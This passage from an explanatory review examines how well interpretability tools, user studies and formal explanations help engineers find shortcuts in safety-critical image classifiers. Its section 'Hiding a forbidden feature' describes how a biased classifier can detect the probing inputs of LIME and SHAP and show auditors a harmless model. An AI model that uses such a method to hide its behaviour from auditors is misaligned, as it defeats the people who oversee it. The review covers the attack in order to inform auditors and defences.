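If removing "never" lowers the probability of "contradiction" from 0.90 to 0.55, Δp is −0.35. A pattern counts as a shortcut only if the average Δp is negative, large enough and statistically significant.

The results differed between networks trained on the same data. BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar network, relied on six. Patterns associated with contradictions affected BERT but not RoBERTa. For film reviews, the system found patterns in the data but found no network that used them, and retraining to remove those patterns didn't help. A tool that examined only the data would have reported faults that the networks didn't have.

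UNMASK also rediscovered two shortcuts that researchers already knew from this dataset, negation and word overlap between the sentences. These faults weren't planted, so finding them is stronger evidence that the method works than finding an artificial tag. Retraining based on the confirmed patterns raised accuracy by up to 12.58 percentage points on a test designed to expose reliance on word overlap.

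The interventions do not always isolate a single pattern. When a text contains several suspected patterns, the language model removes them together by default, and each one is credited with the change. A harmless pattern that often appears alongside a harmful one could therefore be credited with the harmful one's effect. UNMASK can also find only patterns that a language model can propose and write as a program. This works for words and sentence structure, but a similar program for a patient's posture in an X-ray would be hard to write.

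The system never needs a heatmap, because it identifies suspected problems from the training texts. As with the X-ray markers, the soundness of the experiment that follows does not depend on where the suspicion came from.

### What a test team can copy

A team that wants to use an interpretability tool on a runway detector can first run it on copies of the detector with random weights and on many different images. If randomising the weights or changing the image leaves the output looking the same, the team should replace the tool. If the tool produces a score, as a probe does, the team can use 20 or more randomised copies to calculate the p-value described above.

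Next, the team can plant the fault it is worried about and see whether the tool reveals it. It could train 20 detectors on images in which approach lights appear with every runway, and 20 on images in which lights and runways are unrelated. It should then add and remove lights to confirm that the first group relies on them and the second doesn't. Engineers who don't know which detectors are faulty then inspect all 40 with the tool. If they find the fault in all 20 faulty detectors, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05.

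These counts can be used to estimate how much a clean inspection lowers the chance that a detector relies on a shortcut. Suppose one in ten detectors does. If inspection exposes 80% of the shortcuts and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound detectors, a clean inspection lowers the chance of a shortcut from 10% to 2.4%. If inspection exposes only 10% of the shortcuts, with the same false-alarm rate, the chance stays at 10%.

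When the tool raises a suspicion about the real detector, the team should test it by changing the images. The team can remove the lights from images with runways, add them to images without runways, and make equally large changes elsewhere in the picture as a control.

The detection rate for planted faults probably overstates the rate for natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues in 2022 accepted a network as faulty only if the signal changed its answer more than 85% of the time, and each network had a single, clearly defined shortcut. By contrast, the horse classifier's tag appeared on only a fifth of the horse images, and the COVID-19 networks seemed to use several cues at once. The engineers also know that some of the detectors contain a fault, so they look harder than they might on an ordinary project. To reduce the difference, a team can combine planted faults, include ones that spread over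 the whole image, such as blur or compression, and vary their strength, since the most informative fault is the weakest one that would still cause errors the team couldn't accept.

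## Experiments with people who use explanations

An interpretability tool can reveal a fault only if somebody reads its output correctly. Most of the engineers surveyed felt that explanations had helped them, but people can feel this without judging any better. Researchers have therefore run experiments to measure how well people judge. Ideally, these compare people who see an explanation with people who don't.

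### Deciding whether a model is ready for sale

The task closest to release testing is in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020). Fifty-four people from a university mailing list, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, played quality-assurance testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the breed the model predicted for each, and a heatmap. They rated whether the model was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

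One model was sound, and another had learned from images in which each breed always appeared against the same background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. In the other three conditions, the model predicted visibly wrong breeds because it had learned from random labels, had random weights in its last layer, or had never seen the breeds in question.

Participants relied mainly on the predictions, not the heatmaps, to reject the models that named the wrong breeds, so they could have found these faults by ordinary testing. The heatmaps mattered more for the model with the background shortcut. Its average rating was 2.35 with gradient maps and 1.98 with SmoothGrad, compared with 3.88 and 3.77 for the sound model. But with Integrated Gradients, the shortcut model scored 3.05 and the sound one 2.81, so participants who saw those maps didn't prefer the sound model.

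Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet they rejected this model less firmly than the other faulty models. Every participant saw heatmaps, so it is unclear how much the heatmaps affected their judgments. The photographs for the shortcut model also showed dogs on substituted backgrounds, such as sand dunes and motorways, which could have made people suspicious without any heatmap.

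In their 2022 study of unknown shortcuts, Adebayo and colleagues added a control group that saw only the predictions. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog classifiers on the same scale. The researchers warned only some of them that the model might rely on a shortcut. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, scores for how strongly named concepts affected a class, or the training images that had most influenced the output. The table gives the median ratings.

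| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants who received no warning did not reject the shortcut model with any of the explanations, and that those who were warned rejected it only when they saw concept scores. Some explanations still had a modest benefit without a warning. The median rating was 4 for both models among participants who saw only predictions, but 3 for the shortcut model among those who saw heatmaps or concept scores. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so it indicates doubt but wouldn't stop a release. The influential training images lowered the ratings of both models,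 so they made participants more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

### Misreading standard plots

Over-trust means relying on a tool more than its performance justifies. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) found over-trust among eleven data scientists at a large technology company. The participants examined a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the researchers had built six common problems into it. Each participant used one of two common tools, either SHAP or the plots of a generalised additive model, a readable type of model that adds up one curve per feature. On average, they noticed only 2.5 of the six problems, even though they received credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

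The researchers replaced the age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. This produced a spike in predicted income at that age, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran extra checks on the data, found that they agreed with SHAP and was satisfied. But the false ages were in the data too, so this agreement did not show that the spike was real. This is a typical case of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence for what one already believes.

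Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, about half of whom saw plots in which the names of the most and least important features had been swapped. The swap lowered people's confidence in the model, but it didn't significantly change how reasonable they found the explanations or how ready for deployment they considered the model. About two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a local explanation meant, and 1.9% could do so for a global one.

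Participants with more experience in machine learning gave lower deployment ratings, as did those who read the plots more accurately. Training might therefore reduce over-trust, although the experiment didn't test this. Every participant had explanations, so the results can't show whether the explanations improved or worsened their judgment of the model.

### When the explanation is simple and correct

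*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make fewer mistakes with an explanation that is easy to read and exactly true. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. Some participants saw the formula's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but the apartments and predictions were the same for everybody.

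People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed its good predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version. Seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting a large mistake. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't, both in the first experiment and in the second, which used prices a tenth as high.

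The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in the fourth experiment they showed some participants a message pointing it out. Participants who got the message corrected the price more, whether or not they saw the coefficients. Among those who didn't get it, the people who saw the coefficients again did worse.

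The coefficients were a complete and faithful description of the formula, so better explanation methods alone won't prevent this kind of error. The experiments also suggest two safeguards that take little effort. Engineers can record their own judgement before opening an explanation, and software can flag unusual inputs. The monitors that EASA wants for inputs outside the operational design domain could provide these flags.

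### From a group of failures to a hypothesis

Tools such as HUDD group a network's failures but leave an engineer to work out what the images in a group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied this step with 15 computer science students with some training in machine learning. The students looked at sets of 20 photographs in which a network had often missed an object, such as a train or a giraffe. Some sets came from Domino or PlaneSpot, two programs that cluster images by their features and the network's errors. The others were random samples of missed objects.

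For each set, the students described a type of image on which they thought the network did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers then collected images that matched the description. They counted this hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on images of that object in general. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

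With random samples, 35% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only Domino's advantage over random samples was statistically significant. That advantage is one of the clearest benefits in these experiments for people who have to judge a model, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses based on Domino were wrong.

Hypotheses based on coherent groups of images were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the student's description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, against 61% for the two programs overall. Johnson and colleagues think this is because the programs tend to select images with errors. As with the visible teeth in HUDD's clusters, a group of images in which the network missed giraffes at waterholes doesn't show how many giraffes it found there.

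Many tools for checking a hypothesis retrieve the images most similar to those that suggested it, which can reinforce confirmation bias. Johnson and colleagues suggest retrieving counterexamples instead. Test teams could also have several people independently describe each group of images. In their study, three students looked at every group, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot.

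### Inspecting one item at a time

The best results for heatmaps come from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers judged 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. In a separate experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained at least one. All participants saw an AI system's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspicious regions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faulty items and on sound ones.

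| Measure | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps improved the factory workers' results on every measure without slowing them down. Radiologists found the same share of lesions with or without heatmaps, so their improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. Judging by the figures, they correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays with heatmaps and 68% without.

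The two experiments found opposite effects when the AI's predictions were wrong. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, as they would if they trusted it too much. But judging from the AI's accuracy, it was wrong on only about five circuit boards and five X-rays, so these percentages depend on a handful of images. The effect of heatmaps on how people respond to AI mistakes is therefore among the least certain results, although it matters greatly for safety.

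Much of the benefit seems to have come from people accepting correct predictions more often. The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the circuit boards, well above that of the workers who saw only its score. If a heatmap mainly makes people more willing to agree with the AI, it could do harm when the AI is less accurate. Senoner and colleagues also repeated the factory task with untrained people online, whose balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 percentage points, so people evidently don't need much expertise to benefit from a heatmap.

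### Why the results differ

A factory worker can compare the spot highlighted on the heatmap with a picture of a defect-free board and see whether a component is missing. The heatmap only has to point the worker to the right place, which it can do even if it misrepresents how the network reached its score.

An engineer who judges a whole network has no such check, because a photograph of a runway with approach lights doesn't show whether the network used the runway or the lights. The engineer also has to draw a conclusion about thousands of images that nobody has inspected. The radiologists could probably make the check, but less reliably, since a faint shadow on an X-ray is harder to confirm than a missing component.

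Explanations can still help with a whole model when people use them to find something to try. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 people recruited online worked with programs that classify reviews. None of the explanations helped them predict a program's answers. But when they edited reviews to make the program less confident, they did better with a global explanation of the language model BERT, or with the coefficients of a simpler model. They could see the effect of their edits and quickly discard bad ideas. Domino's groups were similarly useful as a source of hypotheses to check.

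The quality of the explanation also matters. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) describes experiments in which 1,150 people learned to predict the decisions of image classifiers. Some received uninformative heatmaps, to check whether any explanation at all makes people pay more attention. These participants predicted the decisions less well than people who had no explanation.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) argues that researchers can show a benefit only by comparing an explanation with an alternative. It also proposes a task with a definite answer, in which people say which image features are relevant to the model. By this standard, the 2020 experiments on dog classifiers and census data show how people use explanations but not whether the explanations help.

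None of the experiments described so far asked professional test or safety engineers to judge a network. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), people looked through the concepts that an image classifier used and marked those it shouldn't rely on, such as backgrounds. Retraining based on this kind of feedback raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by up to 26%. The method also worked well when a language model did the marking, so it is hard to tell how much human judgement added. Professional engineers might be more sceptical than students or laypeople, but experts can also miss problems, as the specialists who inspected heatmaps of aeroplane pictures in 2015 did when they overlooked the padding that the network was using.

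### How a reassuring heatmap could hide a fault

Suppose a runway detector relies on approach lights, but its heatmap covers the whole runway. An engineer sees the heatmap and infers that the detector recognises runways for the right reason. The engineer becomes more confident in the detector, looks mainly for evidence that supports this conclusion, and approves the detector before anyone has tested it on a runway without approach lights.

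The randomisation tests showed that a map can outline the expected object even when the network has learned nothing. Evidence also suggests that people treat such a map as a reason for approval. In the 2020 experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, 30% of participants with gradient maps and 40% of those with SmoothGrad explained their rating of the sound model by saying that the map highlighted what they expected. They were right about that model. For the shortcut model, most participants saw maps that missed the expected part, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a faulty network with a reassuring map.

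In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, participants who were more confident that the explanations were reasonable also rated the model readier for deployment. Each extra point of confidence, on a scale of 1 to 7, went with a readiness rating 0.37 points higher, after adjusting for participants' experience and how accurately they read the plots. This is a correlation, though, and people who are generally easy to please may give high ratings to both.

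No experiment described here measured whether testing stops early, because participants gave ratings, prices, diagnoses or hypotheses and never had to decide when they had tested enough. Researchers could study this by giving engineers a detector with a planted shortcut and a limit on the number of tests, and showing a reassuring heatmap to a random half. They would then count how many tests each engineer ran before approving the detector and how many engineers found the shortcut. A test team can guard against stopping early by fixing its test plan before anyone sees the heatmaps, then using them only to add tests.

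## What can be proved about explanations of single decisions

The experiments with people don't show how much even a perfect reader could learn from an explanation. Proofs partly answer this question by showing that common attribution scores often lack the information an engineer wants, and that another kind of explanation can come with a guarantee.

### Why scores can be no better than guessing

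Engineers often use attribution scores to predict how the output would change if an input changed, such as whether it would rise with the altitude reading or whether it depends on a hospital tag at all. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large group of attribution methods is unreliable for such predictions.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output on the baseline inputs. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

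Suppose an engineer uses a score to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer when the output rises, and sensitivity is the same probability when it falls, each for the network on which the engineer does worst. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so it does just as well.

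If a network f has one input feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, a complete method must give that feature the score f(1) − f(0). Network A's output rises steadily from 0.2 at the baseline to 0.5 at the input, and keeps rising. Network B's output rises from 0.2 to 0.8, then falls, passing through 0.5 at the input. The feature scores 0.3 in both networks, but a small increase in it raises A's output and lowers B's. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any score is compatible with any behaviour near the input, because the network's output can vary further away in ways that change the score without changing that behaviour.

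The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the engineer is asking about, and that the class of models is rich enough to bend freely outside that range. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and the scores describe linear models correctly.

The choice of baseline can reverse a score's sign. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of the function x₁ − x₂² at the input (16, 4), where a small increase in x₂ lowers the output. The Shapley value of x₂ is −3 if x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the background data, but +12 if it is spread evenly between 2 and 8.

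The theorem is about the worst network in the class, so it doesn't prove that scores are useless for the networks engineers train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict how the output would respond to changes in one feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the three image datasets. The image result is weak evidence about heatmaps as engineers use them, because the experiment changed single pixels and engineers look at whole regions.

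The theorem does not apply to some methods. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes, as it was for the smoke alarm. An engineer can also run the network on changed inputs instead of using the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a watermark of ten pixels and a network whose output changes no faster than its input. They calculate that if changing the pixels by up to 5% moves the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs would detect this with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method is practical only when the engineer already suspects a few of them.

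*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the theorem is unsurprising, since nobody should expect one number per feature to capture a very complex function. It proves that per-feature attributions also fail on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair in order) all at once. Suppose two equally accurate networks predict fuel use, one mainly from airspeed and the other mainly from engine power, which rises with airspeed. A faithful ranking has to put airspeed first for one network and engine power first for the other, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong for one of them unless it leaves the two features tied. An engineer who retrains a network may therefore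 see the top feature change even though the network works as well as before.

### Hiding a forbidden feature

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to deceive the engineer. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) considered a company that wants to sell a biased classifier and must let a regulator query it. LIME and SHAP both alter an input many times and record how the output changes. The altered inputs tend to differ from real data, so a program can learn to recognise them.

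Slack and colleagues used this to disguise classifiers that decided by race or gender alone. They trained a second program to tell real records from altered ones, and combined it with a harmless classifier ψ that ignores the forbidden feature:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Real people get the biased decision f(x), while the explanation tools mostly get outputs from ψ. The table gives results on held-out records for a harmless classifier that used one feature.

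| | Criminal defendants | US communities | Loan applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME no longer ranked the forbidden feature first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP no longer ranked the forbidden feature first | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Disguise against LIME: same decision as the biased classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Disguise against SHAP: same decision as the biased classifier | 91% | 75% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to deceive, and deceiving it meant that the disguised classifier made a different decision from the biased one for up to a quarter of the real records. The deception also failed when the second program was bad at recognising altered inputs, and a disguise built for LIME didn't work against SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) is one of the later attempts to resist such attacks.

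The attack matters most to an auditor whose supplier has something to hide, who can only query the system, and who relies on tools that alter inputs. Even then, a simpler check, a table of decisions by race or gender, would have exposed the bias in these classifiers, because they had to discriminate on real records to serve their purpose. That check is harder when a shortcut relies on a feature nobody has thought to record, such as approach lights.

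An honest supplier's explanations can be misleading in a similar way. Some tools explain a decision by covering parts of the image with grey patches. If the network behaves oddly on patched images, the explanation will partly reflect that odd behaviour, which may never occur in service.

### Sets of features that force a decision

Logic offers a different kind of explanation. A sufficient reason is a set of input features that forces the decision when they keep their values, whatever the other features do, and from which no feature can be dropped. Researchers also call it an abductive explanation. For an input x and a set of features A, the first condition is

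$$\text{for every } x':\quad x'_A = x_A \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') = f(x)$$

"Smallest" here means only that every feature in the set is needed. Another sufficient reason for the same decision may contain fewer features.

If the two smoke detectors can report only 0 or 1, the smoke alarm computes x₁ OR x₂. The alarm sounds at the input (1, 0). Fixing x₁ at 1 guarantees that it sounds, so feature 1 alone is a sufficient reason. If only x₂ is fixed at 0, the output still depends on x₁. Feature 2 is in no sufficient reason, so it counts as irrelevant to this decision.

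Shapley values give a different answer. The usual definition for SHAP takes the average output over the features that aren't fixed. If all four inputs are equally likely, the averages are:

| Features fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 0 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 |

There are two orders in which to fix the features, so the scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\left[\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\left(1-\tfrac12\right)\right]=\tfrac38, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\left[\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac34\right)+(1-1)\right]=-\tfrac18$$

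The irrelevant feature gets a score of −1/8. The relevant feature scores higher in this example, but that isn't guaranteed. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a model with two binary features whose output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. At (1, 1), feature 1 alone determines the output, yet its Shapley value is 0, while the irrelevant feature 2 scores 1/4.

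### Do Shapley values mislead?

The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and several co-authors conclude from examples that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter to a decision. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) showed that even exactly computed values can give weight to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proved that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls the approach "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that it counts sets of features that should not affect the explanation.

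One objection was that the examples are artificial. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) responded in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* by constructing smooth regression models with the same problem. Smoothness therefore doesn't prevent the problem, but these models don't show how often it arises in trained networks.

Shapley values can be defended as the answer to a different question. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) describes a feature's value as its average contribution over sets of features. By that definition, −1/8 is correct. With neither detector's reading known, the expected output is 3/4, and learning that the second detector reports 0 lowers it to 1/2, a contribution of −1/4. If the first detector's reading is already known, the second adds nothing, so the average is −1/8. The zero in the other example is also an average,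 of contributions of +1/4 and −1/4.

Both sides have the mathematics right, but they disagree about what "importance" should mean. The critics' point is still serious for safety work, because an engineer who sees a score of zero will probably assume that the feature had no effect on the decision. The average also includes inputs unrelated to the decision. In the two-feature model, the score of x₂ is one eighth of the difference between the two outputs for x₁ = 0, so changing those outputs can produce any score without affecting any case where x₁ = 1. *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled (Extended Version)* (2025) uses this method to set scores at will.

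The critics propose keeping Shapley's formula but replacing the average output with a measure based on sufficient reasons. For example, a set of features could be worth 1 if it forces the decision and 0 if it doesn't. For the smoke alarm at (1, 0), feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

Sufficient reasons can also mislead. Feature 2 is irrelevant at (1, 0), but the alarm does use it, and at (0, 1) it is the only feature that matters. At (1, 1), each detector is a sufficient reason by itself. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one decision can have several such explanations, and a program that computes just one may leave out the one that matters. Suppose a network reports a runway if it sees either runway markings or approach lights. For a photograph with both, the program might return only the markings. The engineer would then not learn that the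 network accepts lights alone, a shortcut that a photograph with lights but no runway would expose.

### How VeriX finds the pixels

For photographs, the definition is usually too strict. If the other pixels can take any value, almost the whole image may be needed to force the decision. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) therefore lets each of the other pixels change by at most a set amount ε, such as 5% of the brightness range.

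VeriX sorts the pixels one at a time into those that may vary and those that belong to the explanation. For each pixel, it uses the verification program Marabou to check whether the decision can change if this pixel and all those already free to vary move by up to ε, while the rest stay fixed. If Marabou proves that the decision can't change, the pixel becomes free. If Marabou finds a counterexample, VeriX adds the pixel to the explanation and keeps the counterexample, which shows one way to change the decision.

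The explanation depends on the order in which the program tries to free the inputs. For the smoke alarm at (1, 1), with readings free to move over their full range, a program that starts with x₁ can free it, because x₂ keeps the alarm sounding, but must then keep x₂. If it starts with x₂, it ends up keeping x₁. VeriX starts with the pixels that affect the network's confidence least. On handwritten digits, this gave explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order.

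The networks in the main comparison were small. The digit classifier had two hidden layers of ten units each and was 92% accurate. A traffic-sign classifier had two small convolutional layers and a layer of 20 units.

| | Digits, ε = 5% | Traffic signs, ε = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the image | 784 | 1,024 |
| Pixels in the explanation | 181 | 357 |
| Time per image | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |

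Wu and colleagues also tested Anchors, a faster method that looks for parts of an image that almost guarantee the decision. They kept those parts and replaced the rest with other pictures. Over 1,000 such replacements per image, only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations never failed. They list VeriX as 100% robust in the same table, but that figure refers to changes of at most ε. Nobody ran the replacement test on VeriX's explanations, and VeriX's guarantee doesn't cover such replacements.

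For larger networks, Wu and colleagues used a faster, approximate verification program. When this program is inconclusive about a pixel, VeriX keeps the pixel, so the explanation is still correct but larger. On a traffic-sign network with about 106,000 ReLU units, computing one explanation took nearly two and a half hours.

### Progress since 2024

Later work has mainly reduced the number of tasks the solver must complete and the computation each one requires. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which tries to free pixels in batches. It reported explanations 38% smaller on traffic signs and 90% less computing time on digits. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a simplified version of the network and refines it where necessary.

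De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reuse results from one solver task in the next. On a digit network with 20 hidden units, this cut the average time from 183 seconds for the pixel-by-pixel method to 21 seconds. They also changed what happens when the solver runs out of time on a pixel. Earlier methods put the pixel in the explanation and held it fixed, while the new method labels it "unknown" and lets it vary in later tasks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The table shows their results for digits, with the new treatment in the last two rows.

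| Hidden units | Allowed change ε | Pixels in the explanation, out of 784 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 20% | 83 | 48 seconds |
| About 25,000 | 25% | 255 | 10 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 25% | 457 | 74 minutes |

The last row is an average of only three images. On the same images, the older method took about four hours and found no counterexamples, while the new one found them for 207 of the 457 pixels. The two largest networks had also been trained in a way that makes them easier to verify. At 74 minutes each, the gaze detector's 5,371 failures would take one machine about nine months.

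In *FAME*, a project of Airbus and two research institutes, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) removed the need to choose an order. They point out that choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. A program also cannot test each pixel separately and free all those that pass, because it may be safe to free either of two features alone but not both together, as with the two detectors at (1, 1).

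FAME instead computes an upper limit on how much each pixel could help a rival class. It frees a set of pixels S if, for every rival class i,

$$b_i + \sum_{j\in S} c_{ij} \le 0$$

Here bᵢ bounds the rival's lead over the chosen class on the original image, and cᵢⱼ is the most that pixel j could add to that lead. bᵢ is negative if the chosen class is safely ahead. If bᵢ is −2.0 and four pixels could add 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the program can free the first three together, which could add 1.9, but not all four, which could add 2.8. With this method, Boumazouza and colleagues produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on small colour photographs. Because its bounds are conservative, FAME may keep pixels that an exact method would free.

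### What the guarantee leaves out

An explanation made up of 457 out of 784 pixels is hard to read. For colour photographs, De Palma and colleagues' largest network needed 733 of 1,024 pixels. They suggest looking first at the pixels with counterexamples. In one digit, these pixels pointed to a recognisable change of shape. This helps a reader but gives up part of the original aim, because those pixels alone don't guarantee the decision.

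The guarantee is also easy to overstate, because it holds only while the pixels in the explanation stay exactly as they are. Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre of a taxiway using a camera on the wing. The explanations included the centreline and the more remote line, as one would hope. But the proof doesn't support their suggestion that, with ε at 5%, modest changes in brightness due to the weather won't compromise taxiing, because a change in the weather affects every pixel. If the estimate were safe under any 5% change, the explanation would be empty. When a pixel is in the explanation, the solver has usually found a change of this size that moved the estimate too far.

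Guarantees for language models are narrower still. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified a circuit with three connections that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2. The proof covers 1,280 listed prompts, and the researchers first had to remove the model's normalisation steps and replace some of its attention heads with short programs.

Both small and large values of ε cause problems for engineers looking for shortcuts. Dimming approach lights by 5% doesn't remove them, so a detector that depends on the lights may give the same answer, and VeriX may leave them out of the explanation as irrelevant. If ε is large enough to erase the lights, every other pixel can change just as much, and the explanation could grow to cover most of the image. An engineer who already suspects the lights can avoid this by letting only their pixels vary, over the full brightness range,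 and using the solver to check whether the decision can change. This takes one check instead of hundreds, and the result is easy to read, but it covers only one photograph.

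## Verifying properties stated in human-readable features

A verification program can check what happens when some pixels become up to 5% brighter, but it can't check whether a network detects every pedestrian, because nobody has a formula for "pedestrian".

This problem doesn't arise when the inputs are already meaningful quantities. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which solvers compared a collision-avoidance network with its lookup table across 304,000 boxes. Each box covered a range of distances and angles between two aircraft, so engineers knew what a proof about a box meant.

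For camera images, interpretability tools might let engineers state properties in terms of features such as wheels or runway markings, which individual pixels don't represent. If engineers knew which internal activations stood for those features, a solver could check properties of the activations instead of the pixels.

### Tracing neurons to features

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, proposed that engineers link individual neurons to the features that activate them, as a substitute for tracing requirements to code. Engineers would also replace structural coverage with formal analysis, and check the training data as a new kind of specification, for instance by confirming that it contains no risky driving.

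Tracing is easy for the smoke alarm, whose one hidden unit is on exactly when there is too little smoke for an alarm.

Cheng and colleagues tried their approach on networks that suggest motorway manoeuvres from 84 inputs, including the car's own speed and data on the nearest vehicles. The safety property was that a network never suggests a high leftward speed when a vehicle is on the left. For five networks, a solver found the highest leftward speed each could suggest in this situation, and these maximums ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second. For the largest network, the solver ran out of time before finding the maximum, but it proved in about three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 metres per second. The networks had all learned from the same data, but not all of them met the safety requirement, so checking the data wasn't enough to ensure safety.

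"A vehicle on the left" was already one of the inputs, so the proofs didn't depend on tracing neurons. Cheng and colleagues reported only partial success with tracing. They mention deconvolution as a method for it, which projects a neuron's activation back onto the input.

### Rules about activations

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that looks for rules about groups of neurons. Each rule has the form

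$$\text{for every } x:\quad \sigma(F_l(x)) \Rightarrow P(F(x))$$

Here F_l(x) is the activations in layer l, σ is a condition on them, and P is a property of the network's output. One such rule for the smoke alarm is that if the hidden unit is off, the output is 1.

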